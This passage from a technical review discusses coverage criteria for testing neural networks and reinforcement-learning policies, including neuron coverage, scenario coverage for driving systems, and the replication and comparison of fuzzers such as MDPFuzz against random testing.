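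Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one of these estimates, the CLEVER score (between −0.16 and −0.29), and no significant correlation with the other. Strong activation coverage was the only measure that correlated positively with robustness, and it did so weakly and on only one of the two datasets. Networks whose coverage rose more after retraining did not gain more robustness.

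The first of these results is less relevant to fuzzing than it seems, because Dong and colleagues ran the same standard test set on every network. They learned whether networks with high coverage are robust, but someone fuzzing a single network needs to know whether tests that add coverage are more likely to fail.

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) addressed that question more directly by deliberately changing coverage. They added a term that rewarded higher neuron coverage to projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly makes slight changes to an image's pixels to increase the network's error. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the extra term made the attack worse at producing adversarial images. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) adds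 that the resulting images can be less natural and that higher coverage can go with finding fewer faults. This may be partly because any second goal pulls a search away from the first. Even so, the result counts against the idea that new coverage leads towards failures.

Yang and colleagues separated the effect of coverage from that of failure more cleanly. They repeated and extended an earlier experiment by Yan and colleagues on four image datasets, using a fuzzer that rotates, blurs or brightens images. They divided the images that a network misclassified into those that increased coverage and those that didn't, then retrained networks on each group and compared the results on 11 measures of quality. None differed significantly (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). The experiment could have missed a small advantage, but a small advantage wouldn't justify the overhead of recording every neuron.

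In the same study, gradient-based attacks caused significantly more misclassifications than the coverage-guided fuzzer did. That advantage matters less for testing policies, because a tester usually can't compute gradients through a driving simulator as they can through an image classifier.

### The replies

Kim and colleagues reply that the critics judged coverage by the wrong standard. They point out that a single failing test of an ordinary program usually covers less code than a large set of passing tests, and nobody takes this as an argument against code coverage. They also object that the field relies too much on adversarial images, which are only one kind of fault. In one experiment, they used 101 versions of a network with deliberately introduced defects. The standard test set exposed 44 of them, and a set of slightly perturbed images, none of which had changed the original network's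 answer, exposed 46. Tests that a network passes can therefore be worth keeping for its next version.

Yang and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that coverage-guided fuzzing finds different failures from gradient-based attacks. Retraining on images from those attacks didn't repair the failures the fuzzer had found, and accuracy on the fuzzer's images even fell. But the fuzzer could also rotate and blur images, and the images that added coverage were no more useful for retraining than the others, so coverage may not explain the difference.

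Other defenders accept that the early criteria were too crude and have built better ones. Guo and colleagues' survey of 89 papers describes criteria based on the neurons that matter most to a decision, on paths through several layers, and on cause and effect between neurons. The best known of the newer measures is NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023. For a layer l with m neurons, it averages the absolute covariances between their outputs across all tests:

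NLCₗ = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The total is the sum over all layers. NLC has no threshold to set and takes account of how neurons vary together.

Kim and colleagues show that NLC lacks some basic properties of a coverage measure. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so coverage falls. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. One layer also contributed over 89% of the total. Kim and Yoo had helped to develop surprise adequacy, a competing measure, but these objections follow from the formula and are easy to check. They agree that NLC could still guide a test generator. The bigger problem is that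 none of the new formulas supplies the step missing from the original argument, so researchers have to show by experiment that each one helps to find failures.

### Newer results on transformers and language models

Few coverage criteria existed for the networks behind today's agents by April 2025, when Guo and colleagues stopped collecting papers for their survey. The survey lists one criterion designed for transformers, the architecture of LLMs, and two groups of criteria designed for reinforcement learning. One of these groups measures states and actions instead of neurons.

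*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on five language models and four tasks, the broadest such test so far. It used openly available models from families such as BERT, GPT-2, LLaMA and T5, because the tester has to read the activations. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, so the criteria were evidently responding to how new an input was, whether or not the model got it wrong.

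Coverage was better at measuring variety. It tracked the diversity of the inputs' distribution in 26 of 33 configurations, and their spread across categories in 30. This is useful for tasks such as spotting a test set full of near-duplicates, though variety is also the easiest thing for a measure of varied activations to detect. When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide the generation of new inputs, the number of adversarial examples rose slightly, by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction. Recording the activations of a very large model could easily take more compute than that gain justifies.

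Coverage can also count the features found by a sparse autoencoder, which are more meaningful than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage as the task-relevant features that a dataset activates, and uses this measure to generate more varied data. It proves that the measure is exact only in the sense that it counts the features it is defined to count. The paper does not address whether tests that activate new features find more failures.

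The newer work therefore supports the critics on finding failures, but it also supports a modest role for coverage in checking that tests are varied. Ren and colleagues also tested models on language tasks, with no agent that acts and then sees the results.

### What changes when the network is a policy

There is little direct evidence on policies. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites an experiment by Trujillo and colleagues, who compared neuron coverage with reward for two networks playing MountainCar and found that high coverage did not correspond to high reward. This is a weak test of coverage as a guide for fuzzing, because a good policy may need only a few of its neurons and the experiment used only two networks and one game.

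A policy's observations depend on its earlier actions, so some activations may never occur in a real run. Image classifiers don't have this problem, because a tester can give them any image. If the braking policy always slows down in good time, it never observes a gap of 5 metres at 20 metres per second, and a neuron that responds only to that situation stays uncovered however long the fuzzer runs. The tester could activate that neuron by feeding the observation straight into the network, but this has the same drawback as editing the middle of a run.

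Neuron coverage also ignores when each neuron is active. Suppose the car approaches the truck at 20 metres per second from 60 metres away, and the policy has one neuron that is active while cruising and another while braking. In one run, the car cruises for one second, brakes with 40 metres left, and stops with 15 metres to spare. In another, a shadow across the truck delays braking by a second. The car now has 20 metres left, needs 25 to stop, and hits the truck. Both runs activate the same two neurons, so neuron coverage can't distinguish the safe run from the collision.

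One remedy is to include time in the definition of coverage. Guo and colleagues describe FalsifyAI, a 2023 tool for networks that control physical systems, which counts the neurons that stay active continuously for a set duration. With a duration of 1.5 seconds, the safe run covers only the braking neuron, which stays active for 2.5 seconds. The other run covers only the cruising neuron, because the collision comes about 1.4 seconds after braking starts. With a duration of half a second, both runs cover both neurons, so coverage no longer distinguishes them. The tester would therefore have to know roughly how late braking can start without causing a collision before choosing the duration.

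Even a well-chosen duration can't make up for information the network never receives. For example, the braking policy can't observe ice, so its activations on the first step of an icy run are identical to those on a dry road. They change only once the car fails to slow down as usual, which a tester can see directly from the speed and the gap in the simulator, without inspecting the network.

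## Coverage measured on states, behaviours and scenarios

A tester can also measure coverage on speed and gap, or on anything else that happens during a run, but deciding what to count is difficult. A compiled program comes with a fixed set of jumps, whereas somebody has to write the list of situations a policy should meet. That list may consist of speeds and gaps, traffic scenes or, for LLM agents, interactions between agents and uses of memory.

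### Three jobs for one word

Testers use coverage to guide a search, to decide when to stop, and to measure how varied the failures are. For example, a fuzzer might keep a braking run because the car reached a new combination of speed and gap. A tester might stop once the runs have filled 90% of the combinations. If there are 300 collisions, the tester can count how many different combinations ended in one to help judge whether they are all versions of the same mistake.

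A coverage measure that guides a search only has to lead towards failures more often than chance does, and the number of items remaining can be unknown. A stopping rule requires the total number of items, and a measure of variety requires items that correspond to different faults. Papers often don't state which use they intend, and a systematic review, *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), lists unstandardised terminology first among the field's gaps.

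Higher coverage does not always mean more useful tests. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) simulated pedestrians beside a two-lane road and looked for tests in which one stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. Each test ended as soon as this happened. When there were few pedestrians, those with more decision-making ability produced more of these useful tests but covered fewer situations, because their tests ended sooner. Choosing between the pedestrian models by coverage would then have favoured the one that produced fewer useful tests.

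### A grid over states

The simplest list divides each feature of the state into intervals, so that every combination of intervals is a cell. Coverage is then

(cells that some run passed through) / (all cells in the grid)

The safe braking run from the previous section starts 60 metres away at 20 metres per second, brakes at 40 metres and stops at 15. On a grid spanning speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second and gaps from 0 to 60 metres, the percentage of cells this run covers changes greatly as the cells shrink.

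| Cell size | Cells in the grid | Cells on the run's path | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s by 20 m | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 5 m/s by 10 m | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| 1 m/s by 2 m | 900 | 40 | 4.4% |

So a coverage percentage means little without a description of the grid. The denominator can also include cells that no run could fill. If the car never goes faster than 25 metres per second, coverage on the two finer grids can't exceed 83%. Each added feature also multiplies the number of cells. With 30 intervals each for a cyclist's position and speed added, the finest grid would have 810,000 cells.

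The grid does have one clear advantage over neuron coverage. In the run where a shadow delayed braking by a second, the car was still travelling at 20 metres per second with less than 40 metres left. Even the coarsest grid has a cell for that combination of speed and distance, and the safe run never enters it.

However, the grid records only speed and gap, the two variables the tester chose. A run in which the car clips a cyclist but otherwise stops identically fills exactly the same cells as the safe run. Fine grids also exaggerate differences. Cruising at 19.9 metres per second instead of 20.1 adds ten new cells to the finest grid, although nothing of interest has changed.

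State coverage can guide a search. *Coverage Explorer* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) samples a system's states with coverage in mind, trains a fast approximate model of the system, and uses that model to plan test cases that explore the state space. MDPFuzz uses a statistical model, rather than a grid, to detect unusual sequences of states.

### An archive of behaviours

A tester can sum up each run in a few numbers, called a behaviour descriptor, instead of recording every state. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) used two numbers for each of three games. For LunarLander, they were the lander's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. For BipedalWalker, they were the robot's position relative to the goal and the angle of its body, both averaged over the run. For Taxi, in which the agent drives a passenger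 across a grid map, they were the number of actions before the pick-up and the number from the pick-up to the drop-off.

They then borrowed a family of search methods called quality diversity. Roboticists use these methods to find many policies that solve a task in different ways, such as different routes out of a maze. Mazouni and colleagues held the policy fixed and varied the test case. For every behaviour b, the search looks for the test case x on which the policy does worst:

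x_b = arg min reward(x), over all x whose run shows behaviour b

One of the two algorithms they tried, MAP-Elites, stores its results in an archive with one slot per cell of a grid over behaviours. It works as follows:

1. Run the policy on random test cases and put each case in the cell for its behaviour.
2. Pick some stored cases and alter them slightly, for example by changing the initial push on the lander.
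3. Run the policy on the altered cases and record the reward, the behaviour and the oracle's verdict.
4. If a case lands in an empty cell, store it. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever case has the lower reward.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then list the stored cases that failed.

The other algorithm, Novelty Search, ignores reward and favours test cases whose behaviour is far from any seen before. Mazouni and colleagues gave each method 5,000 tests, repeated the experiments with ten seeds, and compared the results with those of random testing.

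| Result relative to random testing | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, LunarLander | +206% | +152% | About equal |
| Failures, BipedalWalker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Failures, Taxi | +12% | −23% | −27% |
| Failing behaviours, LunarLander | +189% | +138% | About equal |

This works well as a guide for the search. MAP-Elites beat random testing in all three games, and it is simpler than MDPFuzz. Novelty Search, however, depends heavily on the choice of descriptor. When Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of descriptors on BipedalWalker, its results ranged from about 90% more failures than random testing to about 20% fewer. MAP-Elites found at least 11.5% more failures than random testing with every pair.

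The evidence for more varied failures is weaker. In BipedalWalker and Taxi, no method found significantly more failing behaviours than random testing. In LunarLander, MAP-Elites found nearly three times as many, but it also found about three times as many failures, so the extra variety may come from the extra failures. The measure also favours MAP-Elites, because it counts filled cells in the same grid that MAP-Elites tries to fill.

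As a more independent check, Mazouni and colleagues measured how far apart the final states of the failing runs were. In LunarLander, the failures from the two quality-diversity methods were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. They suggest that the lander first touched down in many different places but later hit the same edge of the landscape with its body. Those runs count as different failures in the archive, although one weakness may explain them all. Conversely, two landers that touch down at the same spot and speed share a cell, even if one settles safely and the other topples over.

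The number of cells limits coverage here too. Each run fills one cell, so 5,000 runs could in principle fill the whole 50 by 50 archive. They could cover at most half of a 100 by 100 grid and at most 12.5% of a 200 by 200 grid.

### The space a car can reach

*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) measures coverage using only the part of a scene that the vehicle could physically reach. It calculates that region from the vehicle's current position and motion, keeps the sensor readings from inside it, and approximates them with a simple geometric shape. Each new shape raises coverage. If a car is braking behind a truck, the method ignores a parked car far beyond the truck, because it doesn't change what the braking car can do in the next two seconds.

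In a simplified version, a tester might look two seconds ahead and round distances to the nearest 5 metres. A car moving at a steady 20 metres per second can reach 40 metres ahead in that time, so a truck 60 metres away doesn't count yet. Physics largely determines what is relevant, so this list is less arbitrary than a hand-picked grid, but the tester still chooses how roughly to approximate the shape. A parked car 22.4 metres away counts as different from one 22.6 metres away, because the distances round to 20 and 25. A lamp post and a pedestrian about to step into the road can produce the same shape, although only the pedestrian calls for caution.

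Hildebrandt and colleagues tested the measure on two driving systems in two simulators and found that it had a high positive correlation with the number of crashes. This is more encouraging than the results for neuron coverage. But larger groups of tests usually have both more coverage and more crashes, so the most useful comparison is between groups of the same size.

### Scenario classes and scene graphs

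Engineers who test driving systems often prefer a list they can read, with entries such as "left turn at a junction with oncoming traffic". Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, build one from features that are either present or absent in a stretch of driving. They arrange the features in a tree, so that impossible combinations, such as a lane change on a single-lane road, drop out. Every remaining combination is a scenario class, and

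scenario class coverage = (classes observed) / (classes the tree allows)

Three independent features give 2³ = 8 classes, so a single recorded drive covers 12.5% of them. Schallau and colleagues applied the measure to 1,104 hours of simulated driving in CARLA, cut into 113,767 segments. They classified the same segments several times, using different parts of the tree.

| Features used to define the classes | Classes observed |
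|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes, signs and other road users | 48% |
| The full tree | 26% |

As with the shrinking grid, someone reporting these real results could choose the first row to reassure readers or the last to argue for a bigger testing budget. The full tree left 3,702 classes unobserved, some because of limits in the maps rather than in the testing. The three maps had only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road, so yield signs never coincided with heavy traffic.

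The runs were also spread very unevenly across the classes. When Schallau and colleagues combined road features with other road users, they observed 175 classes, but 15 of these accounted for three quarters of the segments. A class observed once counts as much towards coverage as one observed 11,000 times. Situations in the same class can also differ in danger. A pedestrian "crosses" if they are in the car's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead, so someone stepping out 1 metre in front of the car belongs to the same class as someone 9 metres away.

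A tester can raise coverage without collecting more driving data by changing the scenario categories. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, sorted recordings of German motorway traffic into ten categories, such as cutting in or overtaking. At least one category applied in about 75% of the recorded moments. Adding an eleventh, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would bring that to 100%. Replacing all the categories with "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would also give 100%, but those two categories would be useless.

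De Gelder and colleagues therefore separate two questions: whether the recordings include everything the system should handle, and whether the categories describe everything in the recordings. They address the first with a stricter measure. If C is the set of categories, L is a set of tags such as "truck" or "changing lane left", and N(l, c) is the number of recorded scenarios in category c with tag l, then

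coverage(n) = Σₗ Σ_c min(n, N(l, c)) / (n × |L| × |C|)

This requires n examples of every pairing instead of one. The motorway data reached 100% coverage for n = 10 but not for n = 100, because some pairings were rare, such as a car changing lanes to the right while the ego vehicle merged into a busy lane.

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage against an existing list of 95 traffic conflicts from a large study of human drivers. The list reflects real dangers, but a learned policy may have weaknesses that human drivers lack. People label a small sample of driving clips, a vision-language model trained on their labels annotates many more, and a model that needs less compute learns to copy it. An error at any of these stages can change the coverage figure.

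A scene graph keeps more of the structure of traffic. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, make each road user a node and join two of them with an edge if one is leading, following, alongside or oncoming. They wrote 18 small graphs by hand for common patterns, such as a car pulling out from behind another at an intersection, and searched for them in 17,000 real scenes from the Argoverse dataset and 2,050 scenes they generated in CARLA.

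Overall, the patterns covered 62% of the nodes. That figure measures how well the list of patterns fits the traffic, not how much of the traffic a policy has been tested on. Comparing the two datasets is more useful because it can show a tester which scenes to add. The pulling-out pattern, for example, appeared in 8.2% of the Argoverse scenes but only 0.3% of the CARLA ones. Much of this gap may come from the script that generated the simulated traffic, so other CARLA tests could have different gaps.

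Even when a pattern appeared in both datasets, its details could differ. In the pattern with one car ahead and another alongside, the car alongside often travelled at 12–15 metres per second in the real data but rarely did in CARLA. Checking only which patterns occurred would have missed this. The graph can also change abruptly when the traffic changes only slightly. Mühlenstädt and Bause set the limit for a "leading" edge at 100 metres, so a car 99 metres ahead has one but a car 101 metres ahead doesn't.

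They also trained a neural network to turn each scene graph into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes lie close together and nobody has to write the patterns. But they still had to decide what counts as similar. During training, they altered speeds and distances slightly, deleted a random 10% of the edges, and taught the network to match the altered scene to the original. If a deleted edge linked the ego vehicle to an oncoming car, the network learned to ignore what made the scene dangerous.

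### Estimating the chance of something new

Stopping at a set percentage of coverage requires knowing how many items there are to cover. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) avoids this requirement by using an estimation method from ecology. Biologists who sample insects in a rainforest can't count the species they have missed, but they can estimate how likely the next insect is to belong to a new one. Testers can similarly estimate how likely the next run is to show a new behaviour.

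If f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once in n runs, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new behaviour is

U = f₁ / n

If 12 behaviours have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 runs, the estimated probability that the next run shows a new behaviour is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This is because, if the runs are independent, each was equally likely to come last. The last run shows something the other 999 did not only if it is one of those 12, which has a probability of 12 in 1,000. At this rate, the tester should expect to wait about 83 runs for the next new behaviour.

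The remaining 1.2% could be one moderately rare behaviour or ten thousand extremely rare ones, so the tester has not necessarily seen 98.8% of all behaviours. The 1.2% estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides behaviours. If the cells are so small that every run lands in its own, f₁ equals n and the estimate is 100%. If there is only one cell, the estimate is 0% from the second run onwards.

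If the tester has seen no failures, the estimate can also serve as an upper bound on the chance that the next run fails, but only if a failure always counts as a new behaviour. The LunarLander descriptors alone don't guarantee this, because a lander that topples over can share a cell with one that landed safely. Adding the oracle's verdict to the descriptor fixes this. Böhme also requires that the same input always leads to the same behaviour, so the test case for a randomised simulator must include the seed.

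Most importantly, the estimate holds only for the distribution that produced the runs. If one in a thousand generated streets has a cyclist, the 1.2% estimate is of little use for a city where half of them do. A coverage-guided fuzzer also changes the distribution as it runs, because it keeps mutating whatever it has just discovered. Böhme tested the approach on AFL and found that the estimates improved as campaigns grew longer, but early ones could be badly wrong. Ten minutes into fuzzing an image library, a related formula predicted that AFL would have covered 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but the true figure was 83.3%. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that Böhme and others later showed that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk in this kind of fuzzing. A safer approach is to use the fuzzer to find failures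 and base the estimate on separate runs drawn at random from a fixed generator.

### What full coverage would guarantee

Suppose a tester divides the possible test cases into a grid and runs at least one from every cell, which is the equivalent of executing every line of a program. If no run fails, there is no cell in which the policy always fails. To conclude that no failures remain, the tester would also have to know that all test cases in a cell have the same outcome.

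Test cases in the same cell often don't have the same outcome. If the policy fails on 5% of the test cases in a cell, one random run has a 95% chance of missing the problem. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Doing this for 2,500 cells would take 147,500 runs, nearly 30 times the budget that Mazouni and colleagues gave each method. Smaller cells are less likely to mix safe and failing cases, but there are more of them to cover, and some will still contain part of the border between safe and unsafe.

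More runs don't make up for a feature that the tester left out. A grid over speed and gap can reach 100% coverage, with 59 runs in every cell, without the car ever driving on ice.

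## Finding failures in reinforcement-learning policies

MDPFuzz, the policy fuzzer described earlier, looks for test cases that lower the reward or lead to unusual sequences of states. Pang and colleagues reported that looking for unusual sequences, a kind of state coverage, helped it find many more crashes. Later experiments suggest that MDPFuzz works at least as well without state coverage.

### How MDPFuzz chooses its tests

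The fuzzer works through these steps:

1. For two hours, it runs the policy from random initial states and stores those states in a pool.
2. It picks a stored state with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, E = |r − r_Δ| / ‖ΔS‖, where r and r_Δ are the total rewards before and after a small random change ΔS.
3. It adds random noise to the chosen state, checks that the result is valid, and runs the policy from there.
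4. If the run crashes, it saves the new state in a list of failures.
5. Otherwise, it adds the new state to the pool if the total reward was lower than before the mutation, or if the density of the run, p, was below a threshold τ.

Suppose the pool for the braking policy contains two cases. In one, the car stops 10 metres from the truck, and narrowing the gap by a metre changes the total reward by 0.2. In the other, the car stops half a metre away, and the same change causes a collision that lowers the reward by 100. The fuzzer picks the second case 500 times as often. Many mutations of that case will crash too, and because the original stays in the pool, the fuzzer can keep producing slight variations of one collision. The sensitivity also comes from a single random change, so the second case would have looked harmless if that change had widened the gap.

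The density p estimates how common a sequence of states is among the runs so far. For a run of M states,

p = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ), for t = 0, ..., M − 2

Each fraction estimates how common it is for sₜ₊₁ to follow sₜ. Suppose the car starts braking 40 metres from the truck in most runs. If a shadow delays braking, the car is still travelling at 20 metres per second a tenth of a second later, with 38 metres left. That pair of states is rare, so its fraction is small and lowers the run's density.

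MDPFuzz estimates these quantities with two Gaussian mixture models, which are weighted sums of bell curves. One models single states and the other models pairs of states, and the fuzzer updates both whenever it finds a run with low density. In CARLA, calculating a new run's density took 0.25 seconds however many runs the fuzzer had stored, while comparing the whole run with 1,000 stored runs one by one took about 54 seconds.

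The threshold is harder to justify. A density can exceed 1, and its value depends on the units. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second would multiply the density of a 100-state run by 3.6⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁶, without changing the run. Long products also tend towards extremes. A run of 100 states has a density of around 10³⁰ if each fraction is 2, and around 10⁻³⁰ if each is one half. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most densities were close to either zero or infinity, and that raising τ from 0.01 to 1 made little difference.

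In the original evaluation, MDPFuzz found an average of 81 to 162 crashes in 12 hours, depending on which of the five systems it tested. On ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance task, a version without density guidance stopped finding crashes after about four hours, while the full version went on to find 37 more. Pang and colleagues say the simpler version ran out of cases to mutate, but their published algorithm never removes a case from the pool, so it is unclear how this could happen. They also didn't run random testing for the same 12 hours, so the crash counts alone don't show how much the guidance helped.

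### The replication

When Mazouni and Gotlieb tried to rerun the original code, they found that it differed from the published method in several ways:

- In cooperative navigation, the pool stored references to the initial states instead of copies. Each run altered the stored state, so the pool filled up with final states, and mutating those produced very short runs.
- In the same task, the code generated the changed states it needed to measure the first sensitivities, but never ran the policy from them.
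- In BipedalWalker, about 20% of mutations changed nothing.
- The version without density guidance, which the original comparison depended on, existed only for BipedalWalker. Even there, it spent time calculating densities that it didn't use.

The code also capped every fraction in the density formula at 1, so the density can never rise as a run gets longer. A long run can therefore look unusual just because it is long.

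After fixing the bugs, Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the versions with and without density guidance for the same amount of time. The version without it found more crashes in three of the four original tasks, all except CARLA. In cooperative navigation, they reproduced the original result only when they left at least one of the bugs in place, which suggests that the bugs had affected the published evaluation.

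A fuzzer that skips the density calculation can run more tests in the same time, so an equal time limit favours it. In most tasks, the simpler version needed less than half the time to run the same number of tests as the full version. Mazouni and Gotlieb therefore rewrote both versions from scratch and ran each for 5,000 tests, however long that took. They used the original four tasks plus LunarLander, Taxi and CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart).

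The simpler version still found at least as many failures in every task. It found 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA, with smaller differences elsewhere. This is stronger evidence against density guidance than the first experiment, because the overhead of calculating densities can't explain the gap. One possible reason is that unusual but safe runs fill the pool with cases that are unlikely to lead to a crash. Mazouni and Gotlieb also tried 20 other combinations of settings for the mixture models, and none gave the full version a consistent advantage.

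The results for the two tasks with the largest gaps need some caution. On ACAS Xu, the simpler version's count varied greatly between random seeds. On CARLA, each method had only three runs, and the earlier experiment with the original code had favoured density guidance.

Neither version of MDPFuzz beat random testing on LunarLander, where the policy fails in only about 0.5% of cases. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the policy from 4 million evenly spaced starting conditions and found that the failures cluster together, so searching near known failures should have helped. MDPFuzz never does this directly, because it leaves crashes out of the pool it mutates, but Mazouni and Gotlieb did not test whether this is why it failed to beat random testing.

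### Five fuzzers and random testing

Kang and colleagues ran a broader comparison on MountainCar, BipedalWalker and CARLA. They gave each method 12 hours per environment and repeated every experiment five times. The policies under test were fairly reliable, failing 1.1% of random tests in MountainCar, 1.6% in BipedalWalker and 7.2% in CARLA. The separate policies that screened out impossible tests failed no random tests in the first two environments and 2.5% in CARLA.

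Besides MDPFuzz, the study included four fuzzers:

- CureFuzz, from *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, replaces the density with a curiosity score. One network learns to predict another's output, and a large prediction error marks a scenario as unfamiliar. The published code, soarsmu's *ICSE-2024 Replication Package for CUREFUZZ*, builds on the original MDPFuzz repository, so it may have inherited some of the bugs there.
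- SeqDivFuzz checks during a run whether the states so far resemble those of earlier runs. If they do, it stops the run to save time. This risks cutting off a run that begins normally and crashes later.
- G-Model uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. It first learns from normal runs, and further training then rewards it for test cases that end in unfamiliar states.
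- QDFuzz keeps a quality-diversity archive of test cases with different behaviours.

The table shows the average number of unique crashes. For CARLA, it also gives the standard deviation across the five repeats.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | Tests run, BipedalWalker | Crashes per 1,000 tests, BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 359,301 | 33 | 291 ± 160 |
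| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 444,764 | 18 | 157 ± 7 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 131,919 | 56 | 195 ± 133 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 100,906 | 10 | 188 ± 18 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 87,379 | 11 | 140 ± 58 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 7,413 | 13 | 77 ± 52 |

Random testing came second in the two simpler environments, ahead of four tools designed to improve on it. Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's lead largely to its speed. Speed helps explain why it beat the other fuzzers, but not why it beat random testing, which was even faster. On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz beat random testing because a larger share of its tests crashed.

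The ranking also depends on how long a simulation takes. QDFuzz had the highest crash rate on BipedalWalker but ran far fewer tests than MDPFuzz. If each method had run 100,000 tests at its observed crash rate, QDFuzz would have found about 5,600 crashes, MDPFuzz 3,300 and random testing 1,800. With a slow simulator, the time a fuzzer spends choosing its next test matters much less. In CARLA, for example, every method ran only about 1,900 to 2,400 tests in 12 hours.

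MDPFuzz also had the highest average on CARLA, but its results varied too much between runs for five repeats to establish the size of its lead. The significance test ranked MDPFuzz first across all three environments together, which provides little evidence about CARLA alone.

CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 unique crashes on BipedalWalker in all five repeats, each starting from 1,000 seeds. It may have dropped each seed after one crash, which would have capped the count at 1,000. Kang and colleagues report that both CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds aggressively and ran out of cases to explore within eight hours on BipedalWalker. Their low counts may therefore be due more to discarding seeds than to how they measure novelty.

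### Whether the two studies disagree

MDPFuzz's success in this comparison seems to contradict the replication, but that depends on which version Kang and colleagues ran. They used an "updated version" because, they say, simpler methods often outperformed the original coverage guidance in the replication. They never state outright that this version leaves out the density calculation.

Kang and colleagues probably ran MDPFuzz without density guidance. They describe its guidance as lightweight and driven by sensitivity, and contrast it with SeqDivFuzz, which spends much of its time calculating coverage. Their test counts also suggest this. In the replication, calculating densities more than doubled the running time on BipedalWalker, but Kang and colleagues' MDPFuzz ran 81% as many tests there as random testing, which leaves little time for that calculation. This evidence is indirect, since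 the two studies used different hardware and may have counted tests differently. Even if Kang and colleagues used the replication's code, they could have run it either way, because *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, the package's page on the Python package index (PyPI), describes modes with and without density guidance.

If the updated version has no density guidance, the tool that Kang and colleagues call MDPFuzz is essentially the simpler version from the replication, and both studies found that a fuzzer guided by reward and sensitivity usually beats random testing. Even if their version did calculate densities, its high crash count wouldn't show that the densities helped, because Kang and colleagues didn't compare it with a version that left them out.

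### Counting unique crashes

Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as different if they start from different states or follow different trajectories. In a simulator with continuous states, almost any mutation changes both. If the braking policy hits the truck after starting at 20 metres per second and again after starting at 20.01, those count as two unique crashes. The figure of 11,945 crashes on BipedalWalker is therefore closer to a count of failing test cases than of weaknesses in the policy.

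Kang and colleagues defend their definition with the example of a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions, once because it misjudged the situation and once because it reacted too slowly. That can happen, but their definition counts the crashes as two even when they have the same cause.

They also clustered similar crashes, which gives a better idea of how varied the crashes are. Input clusters group crashes by their starting conditions, and output clusters group them by their trajectories.

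| Method | Input clusters, BipedalWalker | Output clusters, BipedalWalker | Input clusters, CARLA | Output clusters, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found nearly 50% more crashes than random testing on BipedalWalker, but its crashes formed fewer output clusters. On CARLA, it found the most crashes, and they formed the fewest output clusters. One would expect this from a fuzzer that keeps returning to cases where a small change in the starting state has a large effect.

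SeqDivFuzz's crashes on BipedalWalker had varied starting conditions but similar trajectories, which suggests that the robot fell in much the same way on many kinds of terrain. The paper's table lists scores of 8.0 for input diversity and only 2.0 for output diversity, although the text presents the 8.0 as output diversity.

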